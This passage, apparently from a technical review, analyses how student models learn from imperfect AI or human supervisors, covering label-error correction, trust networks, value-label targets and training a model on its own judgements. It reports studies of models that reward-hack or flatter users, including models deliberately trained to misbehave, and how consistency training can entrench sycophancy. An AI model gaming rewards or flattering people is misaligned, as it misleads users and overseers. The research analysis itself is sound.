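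A second supervisor does not help detect correction without true labels. Suppose it computes −2*u* + *z* − *v*, so that its gain is 3 in the first world and −1 in the second. The best student then comes from averaging the two supervisors' labels with weights of 5/8 and 3/8, but which supervisor should get the larger weight depends on the world. Equal weights are the safest choice, giving a student with an error of 2.25 in both worlds, compared with 2.00 for the best weights and 3.25 for the more accurate supervisor. The improvement over the more accurate supervisor comes entirely from averaging, because the averaged labels equal *z*, which the student copies exactly, so its gain over them is zero.

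Comparing supervisors shows how their errors differ but not what errors they share. If every supervisor overrates long reviews by the same amount, this error causes no disagreement between their ratings, so comparing them does not reveal it.

If the student could represent the target (realizability), the developer would know the sign of the gain. For example, if the targets were ½*u* and −½*u*, which the student can represent, the first supervisor's student would have a gain of 1 in both worlds. But the developer still could not tell which supervisor should get more weight. The developer could also recover part of the target from the supervisors' outputs by knowing exactly how each output depends on the target, for instance because each supervisor was fitted to the true labels by least squares on known features. Nobody has an equation for this dependence in a large language model.

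### What a few true labels buy

The missing term E[*g*(*s* − *f*)] is a single number, so a developer can estimate it from a modest random sample of inputs with true labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* calls these examples anchors. The simplest way to use them is to compare the supervisor's and student's errors on the same examples.

In the film example with a gain of −0.17, the difference between the two squared errors has a standard deviation of about 1.4 across reviews. The developer needs about 200 labelled reviews for the sample average of this difference to have the right sign 95% of the time. For a gain of 1.45, fewer than ten are enough. The required number scales with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many labels.

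Checking more supervisors does not always require more labels. In the paper's simulations, the developer had to get the sign of every gain right with probability 0.9. When the students all failed to fit the same part of their supervisors' outputs, about 100 to 110 labels were enough, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When the unfitted parts were unrelated, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

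Choosing weights for *m* supervisors requires estimating at most *m* − 1 numbers, however large the student's representation is. If the expected squared true label is at most 1 for every input, 200 true labels are enough to choose weights for five supervisors with an expected excess error of at most 4/200 = 0.02. Training a student with hundreds of weights directly on 200 labels would usually be much less effective. But with enough true labels, direct training becomes more accurate than combining the supervisors, unless some weighting of them is perfect.

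A random sample can also miss rare kinds of input. If sarcastic reviews make up 2% of the data, a sample of 100 contains none of them about 13% of the time. For a group that makes up 0.1%, this happens 90% of the time. So a small audit can show that a student improved overall but miss a rare group on which it copied every error.

With two-way labels, the developer can save effort by labelling only the inputs on which supervisor and student disagree. Inputs on which they agree are either both right or both wrong, so they do not affect the gain. If the student is right in a share *p* of the disagreements, then

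gain = K − N = disagreement × (2*p* − 1).

For the negative film reviews in the table above, *p* is 0.095/0.12 = 0.79, and fewer than ten labelled disagreements would usually be enough to detect the improvement. For the positive reviews *p* is 0.47, so it would take about 570 to show that the student is slightly worse. Labels on disagreements can be used to measure the gain but not the student's error rate, because they don't cover the mistakes that the supervisor and student share.

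The results in *Accuracy Is Not Value* apply to squared loss and to students that learn linearly from their labels, such as a linear head on a fixed representation. All of the paper's experiments use artificial data. But the ambiguity does not depend on these restrictions, because α and the disagreement do not determine the gain with binary labels either.

### Learning when to trust a supervisor

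True labels from another task can also help if they show which of the supervisor's answers are likely to be right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use such labels in their trust functions, which are small networks that select the pseudolabels most likely to be correct. Trust functions lower the error rate of the pseudolabels before training, whereas an audit measures what the student learned from them.

A trust network learns from the supervisor's answers on a source task with true labels. Its input is the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final word or symbol of each answer. It then scores the pseudolabels for the target task, where the method uses no true labels, and the student trains on the highest-scoring ones. This adds little computation, since the supervisor already computes the activations when it writes the labels.

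For general knowledge, the researchers trained the network on one multiple-choice benchmark and applied it to five others. A correct pseudolabel received a higher score than a wrong one about 92% of the time. The smallest Qwen3 model, one of the supervisors, answered 52.6% of test questions correctly, but about 98% of the pseudolabels the method kept were correct.

The researchers measured success by recovery, the share of the improvement from training on true labels that a method achieves. Unlike PGR, recovery starts from the student's accuracy before this training, not from the supervisor's accuracy. The true-label students had the same number of training examples as the others. These are the results for the largest student in each of two model families:

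| Training examples | OLMo2-13B accuracy (recovery) | Qwen3-14B accuracy (recovery) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random pseudolabels | 74.7% (12%) | 86.0% (87%) |
| Pseudolabels with high supervisor confidence | 75.1% (18%) | 85.7% (83%) |
| Pseudolabels on which two supervisors agree | 76.7% (39%) | 85.1% (75%) |
| Pseudolabels chosen by the trust network | 80.9% (96%) | 87.1% (101%) |
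| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Although supervisor confidence and agreement between supervisors require no true labels, neither can reliably replace the trust network. Both helped the OLMo2 student somewhat, but for the Qwen3 student they were worse than choosing pseudolabels at random.

Mathematics was harder for the trust network, which learned from one set of problems and then scored the supervisor's solutions to a more difficult set. Only 69% of the solutions it kept were correct. Students trained on these solutions still recovered 89% to 92% of the improvement from true labels. Students trained on a random selection of the supervisor's solutions recovered 73% to 85%, so most of the recovery did not depend on the trust network.

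The method assumes that the source and target tasks have the same format. Trust networks became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether a network has transferred successfully to a new task, and would still need some true labels from that task to check.

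## Errors and neighbours when the labels express values

A film reviewer can usually settle the true label of their review by confirming whether it is positive or negative. No one has such obvious authority over value labels. When a feedback model judges one response less harmful than another, someone must decide what would make that judgement wrong before the error rate α and the counts K and N have any meaning. That decision also affects which comparisons count as neighbours, and therefore which errors a consistent student can correct.

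### Three candidates for the true label

Every bound compares the student and the supervisor with one fixed target. For value labels, that target could be the verdict the principles' writers intend, the one a specified population prefers, or the one an independent moral standard requires.

Suppose a user shares a weak poem and asks for an opinion. One response praises the poem, the other politely points out two problems, and the feedback model prefers the praise. If the target is what the people who wrote the principles wanted, and they wanted honest criticism, this label is an error. If the target is what most users prefer, the label may be correct. A student model that picks the criticism therefore corrects an error under the first target but may introduce one under the second.

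With two possible labels, the same thing happens wherever the targets differ and the student disagrees with the supervisor. In the earlier example with K = 0.06 and N = 0.02, the gain was 0.04. Suppose the population agrees with the supervisor on half of the corrected errors. Then K falls to 0.03, N rises to 0.05 and the gain is −0.02 when measured against the population's preferences.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that human labellers can play in training. Under the extension model, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers can overrule them. Under the evidence model, they supply evidence about some fact, or about what a community believes or prefers. Under the authority model, their verdict gives the designers a reason to act because of who the labellers are, for instance a representative sample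 of the public. That verdict need not match any prior standard.

These roles determine whether a developer can measure α. If the target is the authors' intention, the authors can label a sample themselves. If it is a population's preference, a survey can supply the labels. If it is an independent moral standard, the labels in any audit come from people whose own error rate is unknown. Under the authority model, the panel's verdict is the true label, so the panel's error rate is zero by definition and a student that departs from that verdict can only make new errors. A feedback model has no such authority of its own, but it could extend the judgements of a panel that does, as in Collective Constitutional AI, where a representative body chooses the principles.

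Coyne classifies ordinary constitutional training as a mixture. The principles extend the designers' views, but the model that applies them relies on its pretraining for the meaning of words such as "harmful". That meaning may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or both. Careful wording can make the target clearer. For example, if a principle is to choose the response most people would find less offensive, the target is the population's view, even though the designers wrote the principle. But a list of principles can then contain several targets, and the preference model has no information about which principle produced which label. Some conflicts among its labels may come from differences between targets rather than from mistakes.

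### Cases without one right answer

On some questions reasonable people persistently disagree, and no objective or social standard settles them. Coyne argues that the evidence model is inappropriate for these questions, and that either the designers can use their judgement or a representative group can have the authority to decide. For political controversies, such as whether an assistant should take a stance at all, Coyne favours the representative group.

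The theorems can handle some of these cases if the developer redefines the target. Suppose 60% of a population prefers one response and 40% the other. The developer could make the majority's verdict the true label. But even a student with no errors would then contradict 40% of the people. Separation would also get worse, because a rewording that moves support from 51% to 49% would reverse the true label.

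Another option is to use the number 0.60 as the target. Coyne recommends graded measures like this when labels are meant to represent a population's preferences. The misfit theorem applies to numerical targets, but the expansion theorem of Wei and colleagues does not, because it assumes that each input has exactly one label.

The developer would also have to specify the population. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) cites the Moral Machine experiment, which found substantial differences in moral preferences between cultures. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest including the user's stated values in the input, so that people with the same values get consistent answers and others can get different ones. Each input then has a fixed target again, but inputs that differ only in the stated values are no longer neighbours.

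### Neighbours of a moral case

Neighbours should have the same true label. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, so a reworded copy must preserve the relative merits of the responses as well as the facts of the case. Several kinds of change usually do this, but most have exceptions:

| Change | Why the verdict should usually stay the same | When it should change |
|---|---|---|
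| Paraphrase | The act and its consequences are the same | The label concerns tone, so the wording is what the judge evaluates |
| Translation | The content is the same | Norms of politeness differ, and the target is a local population's preference |
| Names or demographic details | They are irrelevant to most requests | A remark is an insult only to members of a certain group |
| Political side | An assistant should treat parties alike | A factual claim is true of only one side |
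| Order of the responses | Position has no bearing on merit | Never, if the label names the response and not its position |

A developer can test separation by writing pairs in which a small change should reverse the verdict. Reading a sister's diary "as she had said he could" is acceptable, while reading it "though she had said he could not" is a breach of trust. The two texts are almost identical, so a method that treats texts with similar embeddings as neighbours might well link them. A student that gave both the same verdict would get one wrong. A paraphrase model can cause the same problem by leaving out the clause about consent. With α = 0.10 and an expansion factor of 6, the self-training theorem guarantees an improvement only if fewer than 2.5% of comparisons have a variant that reverses the true verdict.

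Establishing a rate this low takes a large audit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had a model rewrite everyday moral dilemmas. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites, and both judged that all 100 preserved the central conflict. But 100 rewrites without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%. Preserving the conflict also does not guarantee the same verdict, because some rewrites deliberately added a sentence that shifts blame, such as the narrator's admission that "this isn't the first time I've reacted this way".

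Whether two cases are neighbours can also depend on the target. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features that change people's moral verdicts, including how a text frames the outcome, how emotional it is and how close the people involved are. If the target is what people prefer, a new framing that changes their verdict also changes the true label, so the two versions are not proper neighbours. If the target is instead a set of principles whose writers intend framing to make no difference, the two versions are the kind of neighbours that a consistent student needs.

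### Scattered slips and a closed group

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons, the supervisor mislabels 100, so α is 0.10. Seventy of the mistakes are scattered slips, each the only mislabelled comparison in a family of ten rewordings. The other 30 form a closed group. They are rewordings of one another in which a response flatters the user, and the supervisor prefers the flattering response every time.

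Now train a student that gives all members of a family the same label and otherwise disagrees with as few pseudolabels as possible:

| Comparisons | Number | Wrong pseudolabels | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventy families with one slip each | 700 | 70 | 0 |
| Flattery group | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Families without mistakes | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 30 |

The student corrects all 70 slips and keeps all 30 flattery errors. Its error rate is therefore 3%, compared with the supervisor's 10%, but flattery accounts for all of its errors, up from 30% of the supervisor's. The student disagrees with 7% of the pseudolabels, while a student with every answer right would disagree with 10%, so minimising disagreement favours the flattering student over the correct one.

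The 2020 theorem of Wei and colleagues no longer applies to this dataset as a whole, even though the student improved. The theorem requires an expansion factor above 3, though its proof uses this only for sets of mislabelled inputs. The slips meet this requirement because each slip's family is ten times as large as the slip alone. The flattery group does not, because its neighbourhood is just the group itself, which gives an expansion factor of 1.

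The version that Lang and colleagues restated can exempt small sets of mistakes. If the 1,000 comparisons form a single class and the exemption covers sets of up to 33 mistakes, that version bounds the student's error at 3.6%. But the developer has to know roughly how large the closed group is to choose the exemption, and the student could copy all of it without violating the guarantee.

Checking the supervisor's consistency would not expose the problem either. Its labels conflict with each other in every family that contains a slip but never in the flattery group, so a developer who treated consistency as a sign of reliability would trust the flattery labels more than the 700 labels that are mostly right.

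Training for consistency can also replace correct labels with wrong ones. Suppose the flattery group instead has 40 comparisons, 30 labelled wrongly and 10 correctly, with the extra ten taken from the families without mistakes. A consistent student could label all 40 correctly and disagree with 30 pseudolabels, or label all 40 wrongly and disagree with only 10. Minimising disagreement selects the wrong label, so errors in this group rise from 30 to 40. The overall error rate still falls from 10% to 4%, so an auditor who checked only the average would conclude that the training had worked.

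### How stable moral verdicts are

Scattered errors should appear as verdicts that change with the wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured such changes on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. Four models released in 2024 and 2025 assigned blame in each original dilemma and its rewritten versions, giving 129,156 judgements of the rewritten versions.

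Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts. With α = 0.10 and an expansion factor of 6, the self-training theorem required the supervisor to change its answer on at least 8.3% of inputs. The study used three kinds of small edit, so between 7.5% and 22.5% of dilemmas had at least one changed verdict, which is compatible with that condition. But the models contradicted 4% to 13% of their own verdicts when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. Many of the changes were therefore probably random, and they were most common in ambiguous dilemmas, so they are poor evidence that clear mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours.

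Retelling a dilemma from another point of view, or without the forum's vocabulary, changed 24.3% of verdicts. For over a third of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after small edits but changed after this kind of retelling. Changing how the researchers asked for the verdict had an even larger effect. Only 35.7% of verdicts were the same across three ways of asking, including one with no instructions.

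Newer models appear more stable under paraphrase, though the evidence is limited. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Changing demographic details affected some models more. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of ten cases, and in one of ten when it reasoned before answering.

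A model whose answers are more stable can also make stable errors more often. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) asked two Gemma 4 models which of two arguments was better, in both orders, and compared the answers with human ratings. The smaller model chose the same argument in both orders for 66.5% of pairs, and 78.5% of those choices matched the human preference. For the larger model, the figures were 89.3% and 80.4%. The larger model therefore gave stable, correct answers for about 72% of all pairs, compared with 52% for the smaller model. But it also gave more stable wrong answers, which swapping the order cannot correct, for about 18% of all pairs compared with 14%.

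Neighbours that change the narrator can sometimes correct errors that reworded neighbours cannot. Suppose a supervisor always sides with whoever tells the story, and 30 disputes are told by the person at fault. Rewording these stories leaves all 30 verdicts wrong, but if the other party tells them, the supervisor judges all 30 correctly. A student that has to blame the same person in both versions will match one label and contradict the other, whichever person it blames, so a neutral third version decides each dispute. If the supervisor judges 24 of the 30 neutral versions correctly, the student gets those 24 disputes right. This only works if all three versions describe the same facts, and a change of narrator can easily alter what a reader infers about them.

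### Consistent values can be the wrong values

A judge that always prefers the more harmful response is as consistent as one that always prefers the less harmful response, so consistency alone cannot distinguish them. Wei and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they recovered classes from unlabelled data, because such data determine the classes only up to a renaming of the labels.

For moral cases the ambiguity can be much larger. The theorem without labels assumes that every set of up to half a class expands, which keeps each class connected and leaves only the names of the classes open. Moral cases might fall into groups that share no neighbours, such as cases about flattery, privacy and loyalty to friends. The labels in each group could then be swapped separately without making the labels less consistent. Ten groups allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 fully consistent sets of verdicts, including one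 that is correct except that it favours flattery.

A defender of constitutional training can reply that the feedback model does not have to infer its values from consistency, because it has learned a great deal from pretraining about what people consider harmful, and the written principles specify what to look for. This is a good answer to the worry about a complete reversal. The models Bai and colleagues tested agreed with the researchers' rankings far more often than a reversed judge would.

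But the average can be high even if the labels are reversed in one small group, as in the flattery example. To rule that out, the developer needs some true labels from every group. Five per group would usually be enough, because a supervisor that is right on 90% of a group's cases gets three or more of five wrong less than 1% of the time. But nobody has a complete list of the groups. A developer can also add a principle against flattery and see whether the labels change. If they do, the principle has supplied the missing direction, but someone had to suspect the problem first.

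De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested a related hope, that a model which learns to argue well by its own standards will also judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from classic literature and used a logic solver to check that the two duties in each could not both be fulfilled. The small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments for each prompt from the standpoint of a given ethical theory, then judged every pair of arguments in both orders. Arguments that won more comparisons earned more reward. The researchers compared the trained model with the original, and with the original after it had seen four carefully chosen examples in its prompt:

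| | Original | After training | Four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Training halved the effect of reordering on the model's moral verdicts, although the reward was for the quality of arguments, not for stable verdicts. The model became less stable as a judge of arguments, choosing the same argument in both orders on 52.7% of the human-rated pairs, down from 66.5%. It was no less likely to take the narrator's side after training, and its accuracy on fables fell. It also used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often.

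Four arbitrary examples also made verdicts more stable under reordering (4.3%), but the model then sided with the narrator 48.8% of the time. Only the examples chosen by a person reduced this bias, which suggests that the direction of the change came from the information those examples contained about the right behaviour. Even the chosen examples made the model much more willing to accept the user's framing.

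The experiment shows that a model can know enough to agree with people about good arguments and still fail to improve its moral verdicts when it trains on its own judgements. It is not a direct test of constitutional training, because the model was small and the reward was for the quality of arguments, whereas a constitution can address conduct directly.

### Training for self-consistency

Despite these problems, there is a serious case for training on consistency. Pres and colleagues argue that many failures of language models are invisible in any single answer. An answer that agrees with the user may look reasonable until the same question from a user with the opposite opinion gets the opposite answer. They propose a function φ that is 0 if the answers to related inputs are consistent and −1 if they are not. In one version of the method, training maximises

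performance on the ordinary objective + λ × average φ,

where λ sets the weight on consistency. This has the same structure as the self-training objective of Wei and colleagues.

The practical argument for this approach is that checking whether two answers agree is often easier than writing a correct one, and often needs no true labels. Pres and colleagues do not want models to be perfectly consistent, and warn that a model could avoid contradictions by giving overcautious answers to everything. To prevent this, they keep the ordinary objective in the sum. But if that objective is to fit value labels, it also introduces any systematic errors in those labels.

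The framework includes AI feedback as a special case, in which training makes a model's answers more consistent with its own evaluations of them, whether or not those evaluations are right.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency methods on models they had trained to misbehave. The methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63% of runs, and reduced broad misbehaviour that had spread from narrow training on harmful advice in 72%. Sycophancy, here confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, decreased in only 25% of runs and usually got worse.

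The difference resembles the one between scattered errors and a closed group of errors. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Africa and Mani compared the training labels that a smaller and a larger model produced for the same prompts, and found that the labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. They did not measure expansion, so their results only suggest a match with the theory.

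The effect also depended on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in a base model without instruction tuning, but had almost no net effect in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani also note that earlier researchers had used two of the same methods to reduce sycophancy. They started with ordinary models, whose answers to neutrally worded questions were usually not sycophantic, so consistency training spread the better answers. In the deliberately sycophantic models, the answers to neutral questions were often already sycophantic.

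The change in sycophancy also depended on how the training answers were chosen. Sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points) when the models trained on their own single most likely answers, without scoring or revision, but rose by 7.8 points when they revised their answers first. It also rose when a separate reward model chose the answers.

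## When the supervisor is an earlier version of the student

When Africa and Mani trained models on their own single most likely answers, sycophancy hardly changed. We should expect this from one round of training, because a model that perfectly learns the labels its earlier version produced will behave the same as that version.

### Why a perfect copy gains nothing

Let *s* be the function the earlier version uses to label inputs. Suppose the student's class contains *s*, and training finds the member of the class with the lowest misfit over the whole distribution of inputs. The first assumption almost always holds, because the student usually has the same architecture as its earlier version and could keep the same weights.

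Misfit cannot be negative, and *s* has a misfit of zero. The trained student must therefore also have a misfit of zero, so it gives the earlier version's output on practically every input. Its error equals the supervisor's, and its gain is zero. With two-way labels, the student has corrected no errors (K = 0) and made no new ones (N = 0).

The argument doesn't require a convex class or a realizable target. More unlabelled data doesn't help. In linear regression with 500 weights, 500 pseudolabelled inputs are usually enough to determine the earlier version's weights exactly, so further inputs add no information. This is consistent with the misfit theorem, which guarantees a gain at least as large as the misfit, because the misfit here is zero.

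The student can therefore correct errors in the labels in a single round only if it differs from the labeller in some way. The labeller may have information that the student lacks, the labels may average many judgements, training may stop before the loss reaches its minimum, or the student may represent its inputs differently.

### A judge that reads principles and reasons

In constitutional training, the feedback model reads a principle and may write out its reasoning before it chooses, but the preference model sees neither the principle nor the reasoning. The supervisor here is the earlier version together with its prompt and reasoning, which can be more accurate than the earlier version alone.

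Suppose a model picks the worse response in 20% of comparisons when it answers immediately, but in only 10% when it first reads a suitable principle and reasons. A student that copies the second set of judgements exactly will also have a 10% error rate. It improves on the model's immediate answers without correcting any of its labels, so no theorem about error correction is needed to explain the improvement. The student inherits every mistake the model still makes after reading the principle and reasoning.

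The student might also improve on the labels themselves. The judge uses text that the student cannot see, so the judge's labelling function may lie outside the student's class. The misfit is then positive, but realizability can fail for the same reason. If the judge needs several steps of reasoning to reach the right verdict, a student that answers at once may be unable to represent it.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, measured how much instructions and reasoning improve such labels. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLAIF replaces the human feedback with a model's. The judge was PaLM 2 L, a large Google model of 2023, and the researchers counted how often it preferred the same response as a human rater:

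| Judge's prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instruction, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instruction | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instruction, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

Reasoning added at most 1.4 percentage points, and with the detailed instruction it made almost no difference on the two dialogue tasks. Human raters agreed with each other on only 73% to 77% of similar summary comparisons, so some of the remaining disagreement is probably due to noise in the human labels. The detailed instruction resembled guidance for human raters rather than a constitution. Judges trained specifically to reason may also benefit more than PaLM 2 did.

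### Feedback from a model of the same size

Lee and colleagues (2023) also tested whether a model can learn from a judge no larger than itself. They fine-tuned PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model they used, to summarize Reddit posts. A second copy of PaLM 2 XS, already trained to follow instructions, compared pairs of summaries. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to score well on it.

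With the small judge, human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the fine-tuned baseline 68% of the time. With the much larger PaLM 2 L as the judge, they did so 71% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The labels differed much more in quality, since on summaries the small judge agreed with human preferences 62.7% of the time and the large one 78.0%.

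One possible explanation is that the reward model averaged out many of the small judge's mistakes. But the 68% measures how often people preferred the new summary to the old one, not an error rate, and a noisy reward can produce a better summarizer as long as it favours good summaries on average.

Lee and colleagues point out that this was not strictly self-improvement, because the judge and the summarizer came from different fine-tuning runs. In their stricter test on helpfulness, the judge was the same checkpoint as the model at the start of training. The judge scored each new response from 1 to 10, and reinforcement learning used the scores directly, without a reward model. Evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time.

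The stricter test shows that a model's judgements can contain information that its own responses don't yet use. It doesn't show that a student corrected its labels, because no student learned from them. On summaries, the researchers compared direct scoring with a reward model trained on labels from the same small judge, and direct scoring won 60% of the head-to-head comparisons. The reward model would have been more likely to win if it had corrected a large share of the judge's mistakes. However, the comparison doesn't isolate label correction, because a reward model trained on the starting model's responses also becomes outdated as those responses change, and direct scoring doesn't.

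### Averaging many judgements

A judge that draws a principle at random and samples its reasoning may give the same comparison different labels. A student that sees only the comparison cannot reproduce this variation. With enough similar examples, it learns the most common label.

Suppose that the comparisons fall into two groups:

- On 95% of them, the judge is wrong in 6% of its attempts.
- On the other 5%, it is wrong in 86% of its attempts.

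The supervisor's error rate is 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.86 = 0.10. A student that always gives the majority verdict is right on every comparison in the larger group and wrong on every one in the smaller group, so its error rate is 0.05. It corrects the supervisor's errors on 5.7% of comparisons and makes new ones on 0.7%. In the smaller group, though, the error rate rises from the supervisor's 86% to 100%.

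For numerical ratings, this resembles the favourable case of the misfit bound by Xu and colleagues, where the gain equals the misfit if the student matches its average supervisor. They average over repeated training runs, while the average here is over repeated judgements by one model. Neither kind of averaging removes errors that all the runs or judgements share.

Lee and colleagues had mixed results with averaging. Their judges, especially the smaller ones, tended to favour a response because of its position, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the two results, which cancels this preference. But when they sampled several rationales for each comparison and averaged the verdicts, agreement with human raters fell. The sampled rationales may have been worse than the single most likely one, and averaging doesn't correct mistakes that most of the rationales share.

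### Regularization and early stopping

Training can also stop before the student becomes a copy of the supervisor, or penalize it for becoming one. The consistency penalty of Wei and colleagues does the latter when their expansion premises hold. With the earlier numbers (α = 0.10, an expansion factor of 6 and μ = 0.005), the student minimizes a weighted sum that is at least 0.20 for a copy of the supervisor and at most 0.152 for the target function. The penalty therefore makes the target a better solution than the copy, even though the copy belongs to the student's class. It cannot do this for a closed group of value errors, because the supervisor's labels there are already consistent.

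Ordinary regularization, which keeps all the weights small, has a more limited effect. In the earlier film example, the target is *u* (favourable or hostile), and the supervisor also overrates long reviews, so it computes *u* + 0.6*z*. A student of the same class that stops three quarters of the way from zero to the supervisor's weights computes 0.75*u* + 0.45*z*. Its squared error is 0.27, compared with the supervisor's 0.36. But it has shrunk every rating by the same factor, so it ranks every pair of reviews as the supervisor did. Value labels record only a choice between two responses, so they stay the same. Regularizing a linear score can correct a choice only if it weakens some features more than others.

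*From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that early stopping can do much better when the student can learn patterns that the supervisor cannot. In the paper's artificial data, inputs contain easy signals, hard signals or both. Hard signals for the same class can point in two opposite directions. These cancel out for the supervisor, which is linear, so it does no better than guessing on inputs with only hard signals. In the experiment, 30% of the inputs had only hard signals, and the supervisor was 85.1% accurate, as expected if it got half of them wrong.

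Correction depends on inputs that contain both the easy and the hard signal. The supervisor labels them correctly because of the easy signal, and the student, a two-layer nonlinear network, uses those labels to learn the hard signal as well. With enough data, the student at some point in training agrees with every correct pseudolabel and disagrees with every wrong one, so K = α and N = 0 on the training data.

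In the paper's experiments, further training undid much of this correction. With 20,000 pseudolabels, test accuracy was nearly perfect early on, then fell as the student fitted more of its labels. This is probably because correctly labelled examples stop affecting the weights once the student fits them well, so the wrongly labelled ones determine most of the later updates. The paper's proof covers the early correction but not the later decline.

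Smaller training sets gave different results. With 2,000 pseudolabels, the student fitted its training labels and was still more accurate than the supervisor on new inputs. With 75, it was about as accurate as the supervisor. On a modified set of handwritten digits, the researchers trained every student for 300 passes through the data:

| Pseudolabels | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
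| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The gain rises and then falls, but the student's accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The proof does not cover a supervisor with the student's own architecture. If both models are linear, neither can learn the hard signals, and the student guesses on the same inputs as the supervisor. If both are nonlinear, the supervisor's mistakes must have another cause, and nothing guarantees that the student learns the correct pattern before the mistakes. An early-stopped student keeps whatever it learned first, which may well include a frequent, simple error such as preferring whichever response praises the user.

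Of the earlier theorems, the expansion bound of Lang and colleagues best fits a student supervised by an earlier version of itself, because the bound does not require training to reach a minimum.

### Errors that travel through shared features

More pretraining between rounds can change the features the student computes from its inputs, so that its hypothesis class no longer contains the earlier version's labelling function. The amount of the supervisor's error that the student inherits then depends on which features they still share.

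Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, derived an exact formula for errors caused by random noise. Their supervisor learns a linear function of its features from *n* true labels with added noise, and the student learns from *N* pseudolabels. The supervisor's features span *d*<sub>w</sub> dimensions, the student's span *d*<sub>s</sub>, and *k* measures how many dimensions they share. For Gaussian features, and leaving out a common factor that depends on the noise and on *n*, the error due to noise is

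- *d*<sub>w</sub> for the supervisor, and
- *k* + (*d*<sub>s</sub>/*N*)(*d*<sub>w</sub> − *k*) for the student.

The student copies all of the noise in the shared dimensions no matter how many pseudolabels, *N*, it has, but the noise in the other dimensions averages out as *N* grows. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a supervisor that recognizes a car's brand from its bodywork and a student that looks at the logo. The supervisor's mistakes about bodywork are unrelated to the logo, so they affect the student like random label noise.

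The first two rows below use dimensions from the paper's simulations, and in the last row both models have the same features. The pseudolabel counts are illustrative.

| *d*<sub>w</sub> | *d*<sub>s</sub> | Shared (*k*) | Supervisor | Student, *N* = 1,000 | Student, *N* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 10 | 200 | 29 | 11.9 |
| 200 | 100 | 90 | 200 | 101 | 91.1 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

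The last row repeats the zero-misfit argument. In the simulations with 10 shared dimensions, the student outperformed both its supervisor and a copy of itself trained directly on the *n* noisy true labels, given enough pseudolabels and a moderate *n*. With 90 shared dimensions, it outperformed only its supervisor. With the noise reduced to about the size of the error from imperfect features, the student sometimes failed to outperform even the supervisor.

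The formula assumes that the original labels equal the truth plus random noise. If the people who trained the earlier version systematically favoured flattery, that error is not random, so the formula has no term for it. For errors caused by imperfect features, the theorem gives only an upper bound, which is never lower than the supervisor's own error of this kind.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study errors caused by what the supervisor cannot represent. They compare the student with its ceiling, the same model trained on true labels. The gap between them is roughly the part of the true labels that the student's main features can express but the supervisor's cannot. A model's main features are those that can be estimated reliably from a sample of ordinary size.

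In the example, the true label *y* has variance 1. The supervisor's only useful feature is a mixture of *y* and an unrelated quantity ζ, also with variance 1. The best it can learn is 0.6*y* + 0.49ζ, so its error is 0.4² + 0.49² = 0.40. The student's main feature is *y* itself. It copies 0.6*y* and drops ζ, which leaves an error of 0.4² = 0.16. The student still has the supervisor's tendency to predict values too close to zero.

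This student also has many noisy extra features, which it uses to fit its training labels almost perfectly. On new inputs, these features contribute almost nothing, so the misfit there is 0.24, equal to the gain. The zero-misfit argument concerns misfit over the whole distribution, and a student that fits every training label may still differ from its supervisor on other inputs.

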